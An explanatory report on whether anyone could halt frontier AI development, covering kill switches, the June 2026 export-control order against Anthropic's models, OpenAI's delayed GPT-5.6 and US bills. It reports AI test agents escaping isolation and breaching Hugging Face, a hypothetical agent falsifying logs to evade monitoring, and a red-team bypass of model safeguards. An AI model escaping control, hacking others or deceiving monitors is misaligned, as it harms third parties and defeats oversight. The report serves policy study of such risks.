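# Who could halt frontier AI development, and is the capacity to do it in place?

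## What does the capacity to halt AI development consist of?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable AI systems. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and, more recently, the heads of some of those companies have called for ways to slow or stop that work. Whether anyone could stop it, as opposed to whether anyone should, depends on what the law lets officials order, what they know about the companies' work, what the hardware makes possible, and who is willing to give the order.

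A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed an open letter calling for all laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, which made GPT-4, has since trained GPT-6 Astra, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

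Developers train a model with software that processes vast amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Post-training is further, usually shorter, training that shapes how the model behaves. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

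Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sites that could run a given system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have trained it.

A halt stops development indefinitely, a pause stops it for a time or until some condition is met, and pacing only slows it.

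### Four things that "stopping AI" can mean

Most people who ask for an AI kill switch picture someone switching off a running system. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells Agent Kill Switch for AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, databases and payment systems. An operator can use it to halt something as small as a single request, or a whole session, agent or company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The product blocks the credentials the agent needs.

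*The Law of Stop* (Oren Perez, 2026) explains why this kind of stop can work. When a model "sends an email", it only produces a request, which an ordinary program with access to the email account carries out. If someone revokes the program's access, the email isn't sent, whatever the model produces. But if an agent has already passed a payment instruction to another system, the payment may still go through after the agent is stopped, as Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* notes.

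In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were being tested, and were supposedly isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and got onto the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could defend its own machines, but it had no say over whether OpenAI kept running the models behind the attack.

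Withdrawing a released model takes a different kind of power. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so the order led to what Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls a de facto global shutdown. This worked because users reached the models through services that Anthropic could close. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would not have affected copies on other people's machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) favors preventing that kind of spread because it is very hard to prevent use afterwards. The order also covered only access to two finished models, and a withdrawal of that kind does not stop the developer from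 training the next one.

Stopping one developer's training run requires power over the data centre where it takes place or the people in charge of that centre. A researcher told Nautilus that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at the Stargate facility in Texas. If a government ordered all training there to stop, OpenAI's next model would be delayed, at least until the company found other hardware. Anthropic and Chinese developers would continue their own runs, and the Chinese developers might use the time to catch up. GPT-6 Astra would also still answer questions, since its weights already exist.

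Stopping frontier training everywhere requires power over every developer capable of it, in every country, including any developers nobody knows about. The signatories of the 2023 letter could only ask for this. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed building a stop into the hardware. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and instead make chips suited only to inference. Existing models would keep running throughout, so even a complete stop on training would not shut down a dangerous system that was already running.

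For this reason, Barnett and colleagues treat the abilities to restrict training, inference and post-training as separate capacities. They write that if dangerous systems already exist, governments would need to concentrate on inference, and controls on training would matter less.

### Five components

Any of these stops needs several things at once:

- Legal authority, or stopping power: a law or other valid basis on which someone may order training, deployment or a running system to cease.
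- Information: knowing that the run or system exists, where it is, who controls it, and whether it is dangerous enough to stop.
- Technical means: a way to make the computation or the system's actions actually cease.
- Enforcement: a way to make an unwilling party comply, and keep complying.
- Willingness to act: a person with the power to give the order who is prepared to give it and bear the cost.

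Cutting the electricity to an AI system requires legal authority, a cut-off that works and knowledge of where the system is running, and officials could have one without the others. Colgan and colleagues, who are political scientists, asked what would happen if US officials concluded that an AI system had escaped its operator's control and tried to cut its power. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so swiftly within the law. New legal authority would not be enough, because data centres have backup power on site, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Even with authority and a working cut-off, officials would still need to find the system. In the scenario that Colgan and colleagues invent, an agent feeds its operator falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong for weeks.

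Their paper also lays out the steps that would come before the power cut, which fall to several different parties. The developer or the firm using the model monitors it, and the developer or a cloud provider revokes credentials. Only the developer can shut down the model itself, and that fails if copies run on hardware it does not control. The next steps fall to the data centre operator, then the companies that carry its network traffic, and finally the electricity utility. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) conclude in *AI Kill Switches*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that whoever issues a shutdown order has to work out where the incident originates, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, and whether the developer or another party controls that intervention.

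Someone can know about a danger without having the authority to stop it. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. The child can see the fire starting but has no permission to stop it. An independent evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests its models, is in a similar position when it finds a dangerous capability and no law lets anyone act on the finding.

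Technical means, authority and information can also all be present with nobody using them. Pilots on an unstable approach to a runway are required to break off and go around, and their aircraft can do it. Only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. The problem is probably worse in AI, since a pilot does not lose a source of income by going around. The If Anyone Builds It page *Can we just pull the plug?*, a companion to a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, stresses that today's models run in corporate data centres and that companies are reluctant to shut down a source of revenue.

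Enforcement is easy to overlook when a company cooperates. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, under protest and on the basis of voluntary agreements. The delay is weak evidence of what the government could have done if OpenAI had refused. Conversely, a state with courts, fines and police may be unable to use them against a training run that it has not noticed or that takes place abroad.

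A halt requires willingness among people with the authority to order one. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults said that AI development should be paused. Those adults cannot order a pause, and the president, who opposes binding AI regulation, can veto a bill that would. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Even if the president changed his mind, a halt would still require the other four components.

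### The Off Switch

The best-known attempt to describe the whole capacity is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. The paper calls the capacity an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure with which a legitimate authority could halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. Its examples of such an authority are the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states.

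Barnett and Scher expect an Off Switch to have levels, covering different activities for different lengths of time. The response to an escaped AI system might differ considerably from the response to people misusing one. Barnett and Scher also distinguish between emergency action, a pause of months to years, and a moratorium of years or longer. A government might be able to take emergency action but not sustain a moratorium. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that building an off-switch would not mean shutting down all AI development.

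The definition requires the infrastructure to be in place before the decision to use it. This order matters because new chips take longer to design, manufacture and install than the few days in which a legislature can pass an emergency law. Barnett and colleagues graded the tools that a halt might need by technological readiness, though they call the grades preliminary. They judged that tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and inspecting data centres face no technological hurdle. They put chips that report their own location, or enforce limits on their own use, in the lowest category, for technologies without a working prototype. They also argue that tracking hardware internationally gets harder the longer governments wait, so a halt could prove difficult "even if there is will to do so".

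As of May 2025, Barnett and Scher still counted the detailed design of the Off Switch among the unanswered questions, along with who should control it, what the chain of command would be and how many false alarms would be tolerable. They also asked whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so. Bourgon wrote "We're not there yet" about the world's ability to agree on a stop, verify it and enforce it.

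MIRI favours a halt because it thinks the current course will probably end in catastrophe and quite possibly in human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda, written in April 2026, calls a global halt the only sufficient response. People who doubt all of that may still want to know whether a halt is possible. In response to the paper by Barnett and colleagues, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the frontier AI developer Anthropic, wrote that "we should definitely have the ability" to slow or stop development.

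MIRI goes a little far in calling this ability uncontroversial. An opinion piece in CyberScoop urges Congress to reject a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, arguing that mandatory shutdown controls could introduce new weaknesses into digital infrastructure. A mechanism that lets the authorities stop a system may let an attacker stop it too. Barnett and Scher themselves acknowledge that a government could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, and they rely on careful design and multilateral control to reduce that risk. These risks are reasons to hesitate before building the capacity, but they don't affect whether it exists.

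### Perez's four dimensions

MIRI starts from the whole world's AI development. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, starts from one machine that is already running and asks what has to be in place for someone to stop it. He breaks the problem into four dimensions:

- Technical affordances: what can be interrupted, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects.
- Interruption authority: who may stop what, under what conditions and over whose objection.
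- Epistemic triggers: what evidence is enough to justify a stop.
- Epistemic standing: whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting it.

All four questions have easy answers for an escalator. A button stops the steps, anyone present may press it, the danger is visible, and recognising it takes no training. Yet in February 2026 a man was caught in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and died ten days later. He lay there for more than twenty minutes while riders passed, and nobody pressed the marked button until a transit employee stopped the machine.

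A chemical plant is harder to stop, because an abrupt shutdown can itself cause an explosion or leak. Trained staff must shut it down in a set order, at thresholds that engineers fixed beforehand. Perez argues that with AI agents, it is uncertain who can stop the system, when they should do it and how. The developer, the firm using the agent and the owner of the hardware can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. The regulated company largely judges the evidence itself, and a capable system may tamper with that evidence or work around the stop.

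His two questions about knowledge usefully refine "information". An agency can have a developer's test results but no agreed standard for how bad a result must be to justify a halt, or no staff who could defend their interpretation against a challenge from the developer's engineers. In Perez's account of the June 2026 dispute, Anthropic had the technical ability to cut off access, but the parties disagreed about what evidence should justify doing so and who should make the final judgment on the model's safety.

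Perez also tests his scheme against recorded AI incidents and existing legal instruments, but he expressly excludes the pace of AI development. His four dimensions are therefore most useful for running systems and released models, while the Off Switch is most useful for training worldwide. Neither scheme includes willingness as a separate component. Perez discusses it as a matter of incentives, noting that the party that profits from a system may have little reason to interrupt it. MIRI designs its Off Switch for use when the political will exists, though Barnett and Scher think the hardest part of getting one built is persuading key decision makers.

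## What did the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models show?

The order that took Anthropic's two newest models offline was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Export controls are rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, but giving a foreigner access inside the United States can also count as an export.

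Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, ran behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that seem to involve help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

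### The withdrawal

Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were stress-testing Fable 5 that week. The researchers found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case into writing code that showed how to exploit one. According to media reports summarised by Nolan (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called the administration that evening and the next morning.

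The two sides give different accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. Digital Today, relaying Politico's reporting, says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took about an hour and a quarter to come to the phone. The privacy association IAPP, also relaying Politico, says export controls were a last resort after hours of begging.

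Anthropic kept the models up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Some later accounts, including the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), say that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order. Axios' timeline instead ties the 90 minutes to the request made in the earlier phone call. The difference matters because Anthropic turned down the request but obeyed the order. The order took effect immediately, less than a day after the officials behind it learned of Amazon's findings.

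Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the copy of his letter described in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the letter did not tell Anthropic to take the models down. The withdrawal was so broad partly because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A developer that could might have obeyed the same letter and kept serving Americans.

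### The return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. The National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the National Security Agency all joined the technical talks at some point, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed restricted, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes some sense if officials were worried about who could reach the model, since they could vet a list of organisations but not the general public. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable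 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the order arrived.

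### The stated ground and the objections

The government has not published the order, as Perez notes, but reporters have seen copies. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, working from its own copy, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be accurate, because Lutnick named a kind of misuse that the law covers but gave no evidence that these models made it likely.

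Anthropic understood that the real reason was the bypass, although officials had given it only verbal evidence of one. A person familiar with the matter gave Semafor a further reason, a suspicion that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

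Anthropic's main objection was that the bypass exposed nothing other models couldn't do. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The company also argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, so recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted this done through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic said the order met none of those conditions.

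Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but outside experts also took its side. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

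The technical objection, that weaker models could repeat what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable, seems fairly strong against the bypass as a reason for a recall. It is less effective against the fear of diversion, because what weaker models could do would not matter much if a hostile group had access to Mythos. No official has released enough information to judge whether one did.

### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

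While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

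OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on June 26. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government customers' names and the government gave feedback on them. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

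On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light" for the general release of GPT-5.6. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted." The model became generally available on July 9. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after a back and forth with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

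OpenAI cooperated under voluntary agreements with CAISI, but it is hard to say how voluntary this was two weeks after the order against Anthropic. When that order came out, one person told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". But OpenAI had reportedly begun working with officials on the release before Anthropic's withdrawal, so fear of similar treatment probably wasn't its only reason to cooperate.

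### How the two stops compare

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, through a letter to one company | No order; voluntary agreements |
| Speed | Under five hours from letter to loss of access | Limits from the first day; 13 days to general release |
| Published reasons | None; the leaked letter cites foreign military intelligence | None; sources cite cyber capability |
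| Review | No interagency review beforehand, no appeal process in the letters | No formal decision to review |
| Conditions for restart | Three broad commitments; Commerce may reimpose controls | CAISI tests and unspecified changes |

The legal basis for the Anthropic order is shakier than its effect suggests. Customers mostly use AI models remotely, without receiving a copy, and export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not control remote access. An expert also said that Commerce had never used this power before. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching technology transfer laws to cover the mere use of a model. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode did not settle whether the order was lawful.

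Four members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked, among other things, whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before officials control something as an emerging technology. They also asked what criteria would restore access and who would decide. Kessler answered part of this when he testified in July. Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence, and he said such letters need no sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

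Perez sees value in how officials restored access to the models in stages and tied it to evidence, a process that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. The final terms were vague, though. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. None of these commitments sets a level of safety that a model has to reach. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's last letter also contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

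### Which of the five components were in place?

The June order showed that the administration was willing to act against an AI company's models, which is a little surprising because its own executive order, signed ten days earlier, disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models. But officials were worried about foreigners and hackers misusing a model, and the administration had already put the company on a national security blacklist after a dispute over military uses. Neither the order nor the blacklisting is much evidence of whether the same officials would act against a company they liked, or over a risk of losing control of a model.

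Companies supplied much of the information the government relied on. The government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but it acted only after Amazon called. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities for officials. This arrangement depends on developers sharing their plans or rivals finding problems, so it would work less well for a model that a company keeps to itself.

The developers controlled the technical means of restricting access. Anthropic closed access to its own services, and OpenAI never opened general access. The threat of penalties evidently made Anthropic comply, since a request had failed that same day. Nobody knows what would have happened if the company had kept Fable 5 running and gone to court.

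The June order showed that Washington can get a released model withdrawn within hours, at least when the developer hosts it and chooses to comply. The power Washington used did not extend to training. At most, a letter like Lutnick's might disrupt a training run by restricting the staff, because a licence requirement on an unfinished model could bar foreign researchers from working on it. That could slow Anthropic considerably, since many of its foreign-born employees need access to its models, but the American staff and the hardware would still be in place.

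Neither company had a known standard to meet. The closest was an unnamed official's statement to Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the administration. The official did not say how a developer could tell whether its next model had reached that level.

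## Which US federal laws could stop a frontier developer?

No federal official has explicit power to stop a company from training an AI model. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with lawyers at another firm. An official who wanted to halt a training run would have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, as Commerce did with export controls in June. Five laws are the main candidates.

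### Export controls and emergency economic powers

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Secretary can restrict a model's release and who works on a training run, but can't stop Americans from training a model on American hardware. The act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies generally use to challenge federal agencies. A developer could still argue in court that the department had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but couldn't challenge a decision just for being arbitrary or badly supported.

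The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or regulate transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The transactions have to involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Chinese theft of an American model would fit these conditions quite well, but the fear that an American company might lose control of its own model would not. Frontier developers have foreign customers, investors and suppliers, so a determined president could find transactions to block, but blocking them would put pressure on the developer rather than directly order it to stop training.

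Courts rarely question whether an emergency is real, but they do check whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president's order. When President Trump used the act against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in 2020, two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because the act exempts "informational materials". An AI developer would surely argue that a model's answers are also informational materials.

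### The Defense Production Act, the FTC and computer crime

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and make companies put government orders first. Congress wrote it to get goods and services produced, but a president could try to use it to halt training by assigning most of a developer's data centre capacity to defence work. That would stretch the Act beyond its purpose, and the developer could sue. In 1952 the Supreme Court ended President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because no statute authorised it, and a training halt with a weak statutory basis could fail for the same reason.

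The Defense Production Act is more useful for getting information from developers than for stopping them. President Biden used it in October 2023 to order developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump rescinded that order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC can ask a federal district judge for an injunction, or it can bring a case before its own administrative judge, which the company can later appeal to a federal court. Both routes are usually too slow for an emergency.

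An FTC case can end with a company deleting its models, though. In 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, a photo app, of misleading its users about facial recognition, and the company agreed to delete the models it had trained on their photos. The FTC might also treat a broken safety promise as deception. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists past statements in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would stop or pause development under certain conditions. The FTC would have to show that such a promise mattered to consumers, and it is far from obvious that a promise about training would.

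The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access someone else's computer without authorisation. Federal prosecutors decide whether to bring charges and must convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. After the Hugging Face breach, they would have had to show that someone at OpenAI intended the break-in, which is hard when the agents found their own way out of a test. A victim can also sue and ask a judge for an injunction against further intrusions, but training a model that is good at hacking is not an offence.

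*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about existing authority. It claims that the government could already require American companies to pace development "with essentially no further preparation". Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which officials could enforce by making companies use all their compute for inference. This may well be practical, because only a few companies are involved and auditors could check how they use their hardware. The legal basis is weaker, because none of the five powers clearly supports such an order. It would depend on courts reading those powers generously or on companies choosing not to sue.

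### What Executive Order 14409 rules out

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. In section 3 he told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. Other dangers, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon, would not qualify a model.

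Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. This prevents officials from using section 3 to turn the voluntary framework into a licence, but section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. So Commerce could impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard therefore overstates the order's effect when it describes it as ruling out mandatory licensing before release.

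Section 5 also means that nobody can enforce the order in court, so a developer could not win a lawsuit by citing section 3(c). The president can revoke the order at any time, and it does not prevent Congress from creating a licensing system.

The framework's main weakness is that developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service adds that the criteria might be too narrow, or the review too short to find the risks. According to Slaughter and May, the administration cut the review period from 90 days to 30 after companies objected.

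### CAISI and the "super intelligence" task force

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no power to block a model's release. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and tests models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It depends on voluntary agreements for access. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not include every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the testing.

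CAISI is also small and easy to reorganise. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024, while the companies CAISI tests spend billions. Lutnick gave the institute its new name and mission in June 2025 without needing a vote in Congress. Writing CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would have done this and had the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

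The president has since issued an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", according to Slaughter and May. In October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The task force can coordinate agencies and press them to use the powers they have. It cannot order a company to stop training unless a law already allows it, because the president cannot delegate powers he doesn't have.

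### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three different ways to fill the gap. The table compares the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) |
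|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Computing for development worth over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | At least 10^25 operations |
| What could stop | A running system, or access to it | Development, release or internal use of a named model | All advanced AI development |
| When | After an incident | On a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | From the start, until safety rules exist |
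| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Congress, then a new department |
| Top penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Committee | House Homeland Security | House Energy and Commerce; House Science | Senate Commerce; House Oversight |

None of these bills had become law by late November 2026. Rep. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, wants it passed in the session that ends on January 3, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it.

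Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the **AI Kill Switch Act** on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would cover companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. They would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down.

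They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 15 days of learning about it. A system causes such an incident if it:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend; or
- does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

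If the Homeland Security Secretary determines that an incident has occurred, the Secretary can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but has to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and the request is denied if no answer comes by then. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

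The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power as applying to a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". But the bill's text requires that an incident has already occurred, so an evaluator's warning would not be enough. A system hiding from a monitor counts as an incident, even if nobody gets hurt. A bigger gap is that the bill only lists actions against systems that are running or that people can use, which leaves out stopping a training run.

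The **FRONTIER Act** is a bill that covers training. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23. In September it had six sponsors, three from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Its ordinary duties grow with the size of the developer, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

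- Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations would publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when deploying it, and would report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an annual independent audit.
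- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also retain a licensed independent evaluator to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

If an evaluator concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary would have the power to stop the model but could decline to act.

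The Secretary could use the emergency power only if there were a material risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to be of a certain kind, such as an autonomous cyberattack, help with a weapon or an escape from control. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order for up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to prove the case. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a fresh finding. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model, so a developer couldn't avoid it by slightly fine-tuning the model.

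This is the strongest power to stop a particular developer in any existing law or pending bill, but it isn't a general halt, because the Secretary would need a finding about each developer's model. A "frontier model" is defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so it is unclear whether the Secretary could stop a developer's first run of that size before it passed the threshold.

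The bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the target is frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, and protect minors.

The FRONTIER Act's restriction on state laws may change. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, which Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judges harmful on balance in its draft form because it would override so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act's restriction is narrower. On November 19, Trahan outlined a version that would let states keep laws that are more protective, but no bill text had followed as of November 26, according to Broadband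 Breakfast. Lieu also opposes a federal ceiling on state rules.

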